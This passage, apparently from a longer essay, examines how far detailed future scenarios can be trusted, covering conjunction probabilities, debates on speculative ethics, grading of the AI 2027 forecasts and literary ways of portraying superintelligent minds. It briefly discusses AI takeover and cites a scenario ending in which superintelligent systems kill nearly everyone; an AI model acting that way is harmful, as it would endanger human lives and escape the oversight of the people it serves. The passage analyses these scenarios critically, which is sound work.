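A matrix of ten questions with three answers each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, cells. Vinge noted that scenario planners often do better with three or four stories and a few wild cards, but he found Porter's approach attractive for the singularity and thought that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell. Having a cell in the matrix does not make a story probable. The questions also come from scenarios that people have already written, so the matrix cannot supply questions those people did not think of.

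### Why detail persuades

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 if all the earlier ones have happened. Every step is likely, but the probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so it will go wrong somewhere about nine times out of ten. With a probability of 0.9 for each step, the total is still only 0.35. An author who adds an eleventh step can only lower the total or, if the step is certain, leave it unchanged.

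Readers often find a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, although adding detail can't make it more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another considered a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The second group gave the higher probability on average, even though both events couldn't happen without the suspension.

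The invasion of Poland made the suspension of relations easier to believe because it supplied a cause. A forecaster who had not thought of Poland learns of another way relations could break down, so she may reasonably raise her estimate for a suspension. But she would be wrong to think that an invasion followed by a suspension is more likely than a suspension from any cause.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an outcome because one story leading to it is improbable. If five mutually exclusive routes lead to the same outcome, and each has a probability of 0.11, the outcome has a probability of 0.55. Showing that one detailed story of an AI takeover is unlikely therefore doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely. That would require finding an unlikely step that every route needs.

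### Nordmann's charge and Roache's reply

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticized some ethicists for no longer treating their scenarios as hypothetical. In debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, they began with something that might become possible and ended by claiming that a consequence of it needs attention now. They dropped the "if" along the way, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

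For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure amounted to murder. Nordmann accepted this conditional but objected to turning it into the claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder. The mistake is to treat P(Q|I), the probability of the consequence Q if the technology I arrives, as though it were P(Q). If the technology has a 1 per cent chance of arriving and would then have the consequence 90 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 0.9 per cent.

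Another of Nordmann's examples comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could send 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, enough for about five letters. According to the draft, a similar rate of progress might bring the speed close to that of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no trend led from spelling words by concentrating to communicating thoughts.

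In 2023 two American teams reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. So the forecast was too early, but less far-fetched than Nordmann suggested. His distinction still holds, because these implants pick up the brain's signals for moving the speech muscles rather than thoughts in general.

Nordmann also accused Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. In 2006 Bostrom had argued that anyone who describes 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption, so the alternative is important to consider. Nordmann compared this to demanding that biologists either prove evolution beyond doubt or accept creationism as an equal. Developments in AI since then have made human-level AI by 2050 look much more worth considering. But the inference as Nordmann understood it still fails, because people cannot prepare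 for everything that nobody has proved impossible.

Nordmann's practical complaint was that ethicists were giving their limited attention to remote possibilities while deep-brain stimulation was already changing patients' moods. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She thought ethicists should focus on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable, whether or not it was current or likely.

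Roache's reply is persuasive when the stakes are high enough to offset the low probability. Preventing a harm of 1,000 units that has a 1 per cent chance of happening reduces expected harm by 10 units, while preventing a harm of 10 units that has a 50 per cent chance reduces it by 5. But if the larger harm has only a 0.1 per cent chance, preventing it reduces expected harm by 1 unit, and preventing the smaller harm does more good. Roache is right that a low probability alone does not justify ignoring a harm, but Nordmann can still insist that writers state the probability, or admit they have no grounds for one, before asking people to act.

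Some uses of scenarios don't require estimating how likely the scenario is. Rueda (2023), in *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, calls these uses speculative ethics and distinguishes them from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic foresight. In one of his thought experiments, a cheap and completely safe pill greatly improves people's moral abilities. Rueda argues that even with this pill, a programme of moral enhancement to limit climate change would face huge collective action problems. His argument doesn't depend on such a pill ever existing, because a programme that would struggle with a perfect pill would presumably struggle with a worse one too.

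Other authors put an imaginary technology into today's society to make a present problem easier to see. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, discuss work on artificial placentas that could replace pregnancy. One author they discuss imagines white women choosing whether to use them while black women are pressured to use them, to show how unequal care already is. Johnson and Romanis ask authors to explain clearly why their speculation is valuable and to avoid implying that technology develops along a fixed path.

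Scenarios can also test a principle, as the case of Ada's thousand copies tested "one person, one vote". Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, points out that such a test works only if the principle is meant to apply in extreme circumstances, and that this assumption needs a defence. A voter could say that she supports the principle only for people who take eighteen years to raise. Ada's case would then not count against the principle, but the voter would have no principle for a town with copied minds. Grunwald accepts speculation if its authors clarify what kind of knowledge it offers, but he calls the result exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

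### How earlier forecasts turned out

A scenario presented as likely can be compared with events. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes many dates and numbers, which makes the comparison easier. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that progress on the quantities it could measure had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and it judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

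Predictions of benchmark scores are easy to grade. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025, but the best published scores that August were about 75 per cent. Qualitative predictions leave more room for judgement. The scenario describes the agents of 2025 as impressive but unreliable, a description that would have fitted almost any agents. Because its authors graded their own predictions, the numerical results deserve more weight than the verdicts on such descriptions.

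If events unfolded at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen after about 49 months, in May 2029. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development. In an April 2026 update, members of the team moved their forecasts for automated coding earlier again.

The most radical part of *AI 2027*, which begins when AI takes over AI research, has not happened yet. In one of its two endings, superintelligent systems kill nearly everyone. The ten-step scenario shows how much early success can add to the probability of such an ending. If the first four steps happen, the probability that the other six will follow is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, more than twice the original 0.11 for all ten. But the increase comes entirely from the four steps that have already happened. The success of *AI 2027*'s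 forecasts so far is a reason to trust its estimates for the remaining steps only if those estimates rest on the same kind of knowledge as the earlier ones.

The scenario's benchmark forecasts could be based on a curve through earlier scores, but there was no such curve for what a superintelligence would do with its power. People who expect AI to remain a normal technology could also accept most of the events in the scenario's first year, so those events would be weak evidence for the scenario's view over theirs.

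Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Of the predictions that the scorers could classify as right or wrong, a little under half of Asimov's and Clarke's were right, and about a third of Heinlein's. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Karnofsky took these results as modest encouragement for long-range forecasting.

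The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He judged that most of the famous futurists he reviewed were usually wrong, and he put Kurzweil's accuracy at about 7 per cent. He thought people predicted better when they knew a field in detail than when they applied one big idea to everything.

These percentages depend on how strict the scorer is and how hard the predictions were. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. He wrongly expected underground houses to be increasingly common. Being right half the time is unremarkable if uninformed guesses would also be right half the time, but very good if they would be right only one time in twenty.

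Asimov's successful predictions were about machines that people would build and buy, and they are some evidence that a well-informed person can foresee such machines fifty years ahead. Nobody can score predictions about superhuman minds until such minds exist, and a forecaster who is good at predicting gadgets or benchmark scores may have no skill at predicting what those minds would want.

Some recent authors acknowledge this limit in how they word their claims. In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a paper on an intelligence explosion, the process Good had described. They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. The words "tentative"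 and "could" keep the claim conditional, as Nordmann's "if" does. The claim is also limited to the length of the projects AI can complete, which people can measure, and doesn't cover what a superintelligence would do afterwards.

### Campbell's letter

A forecaster can stop where the trends end, but a novelist has to write characters who live beyond that point. The standard example of this problem is John W. Campbell's letter telling Vinge that nobody could write his story. The anecdote comes from Vinge's introduction to "Bookworm, Run!" in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987).

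Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. Vinge thought the important story would be about the first human with such a link, but Campbell rejected his attempt at a similar story. Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He described the arrival of greater intelligence as a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". So six years before he told the NASA symposium that our models must be discarded, he expected new ones to replace them.

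Writers often express Campbell's point as a rule that no character can be smarter than the author. A novelist who writes out a brilliant plan and the reasoning behind it has to think of the plan herself. But she can spend a month on an inference that her detective makes in a second, and she knows from the start who committed the murder. She can also give a character the moves of a chess program, so that the character plays better than any human even though the author couldn't explain the moves.

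The rule therefore limits how well an author can show a superior mind's thinking, but not what she can say about its results. This matches Vingean uncertainty, where an observer expects a player to win without knowing which moves the player will make. A novel that follows its hero's thoughts cannot easily describe only the results, because its readers want to see the thinking.

### Four ways to portray a superior mind

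An author can show the effects of such a mind from outside. The SF Encyclopedia lists stories told through animals or through people the change has not affected, such as those immune to the biological transformation in Greg Bear's *Blood Music*. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), scientists have studied a planet-wide ocean for about a century. The ocean somehow keeps the planet in an orbit that should be unstable and creates living copies of people from the scientists' memories. The scientists name and classify the huge shapes that rise from it, but never learn what the ocean is doing or whether it means anything by it.

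The scientists in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* can say a great deal about the alien ocean and predict some of its behaviour, but they do not understand it. The novel is not evidence that real scientists would fail in the same way, because Lem chose to make his scientists fail.

A second technique is to describe a mind by what it is not. In *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the critic Nora Khan calls her imaginary machine "She", then immediately adds that it is neither a she nor a he, and that its purpose is neither malign nor benevolent. Such sentences remove assumptions that readers make without noticing, but they leave most of the description open. If a mind could vary in ten independent yes-or-no features, there would be 1,024 possible kinds, and ruling out one answer for three of those features would still leave 128.

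Khan also wants images that don't resemble humans, such as a swarm, a star system or a hurricane. Bostrom had recommended the hurricane to a journalist because it is strong and indifferent. But a hurricane differs critically from a superintelligence because it does not notice a sea wall and look for a way round it. Khan addresses this by giving the hurricane a goal, to balance heat, which it must reach whatever the consequences. Her image therefore depends on the idea of purpose that it was meant to replace.

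Other authors limit the mind so that they can portray it. The title character of Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is an American military computer that loses interest in war and lectures to scientists about humankind and itself. It has to simplify its thoughts for them, so Lem only had to write the simplified version. Another computer in the book, Honest Annie, does not talk to people, and readers learn almost nothing about what it thinks.

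In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge had to invent a law of physics to put characters with human-level minds in the same galaxy as superhuman ones. The galaxy has zones that limit how intelligent anything inside them can be, and godlike minds can exist only in the outermost one. In the Slow Zone, where Earth lies, technical progress levels off within a few hundred years, and people look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams". Vinge said that the zones gave him a playing field for different possibilities.

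Finally, in Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a posthuman who may be the reader's future self asks her to recall the best moments of her life and treat them as a hint of something far better. This is a sensible way to point to an experience nobody can describe, since it starts from one the reader has had. But the letter is even weaker evidence than the vampires' praise, because a present-day human wrote it. Bostrom's case for posthuman life therefore has to rest on his other arguments.

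### Arguing from an invented case

Some philosophers think that a story can support a conclusion about real life, even though its events are invented. In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) bases an argument on Eileen Gunn's story "Stable Strategies for Middle Management". Margaret, an office worker, buys radical genetic enhancements to help her get a management job, and readers can see that the enhancements probably won't improve her life. Stoner argues that our position is similar enough to Margaret's that radical enhancement would probably be a mistake for us too.

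Under Bartha's standard for analogies, whether the story applies to real enhancements depends on why Margaret's plan is a mistake. If the enhancements fail only because Gunn wrote it that way, nothing follows about real ones. But if the plan is a mistake because Margaret chooses irreversible changes to suit an ambition she may not keep, real people could make the same mistake, and a reader can check whether they do. The story is then useful in the way that Earth's mountains were useful to Galileo, because it helps people notice a reason that would be just as good without the story.

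### What utopias leave out

In *Archaeologies of the Future* (2005), the literary critic Fredric Jameson argues that utopias are informative because their failures reveal the limits of our imagination, and that the best utopias are those that fail most comprehensively. Authors who try to describe a completely different society will keep some features of their own society without noticing. In Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888), for example, Boston in the year 2000 has abolished wages and private business, but women still work in a separate organization from men.

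The same thing happens with invented minds. Khan quotes the poet Jackie Wang, who visited a UFO museum in Roswell and found that the aliens there were humans with larger heads and fewer fingers. Nordmann similarly complained that people describe enhanced humans by increasing one trait at a time, such as intelligence or lifespan. Wang's own alien is much stranger, since it communicates in smells and telepathic song, dies every night and comes back to life in the morning, but she still made it by combining things that readers already know.

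Jameson's view usefully directs readers of utopias and posthuman stories to what the author failed to change. It is less convincing as proof that people cannot imagine anything radically different, because some of the failures come from the demands of storytelling. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter, in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, observes that mainstream science fiction often begins with a radical idea and takes it back at the end, when the plot needs a resolution. Physicists, who don't have to resolve a plot, have used equations to describe quantum states that nobody can picture, and have tested what follows from those equations.
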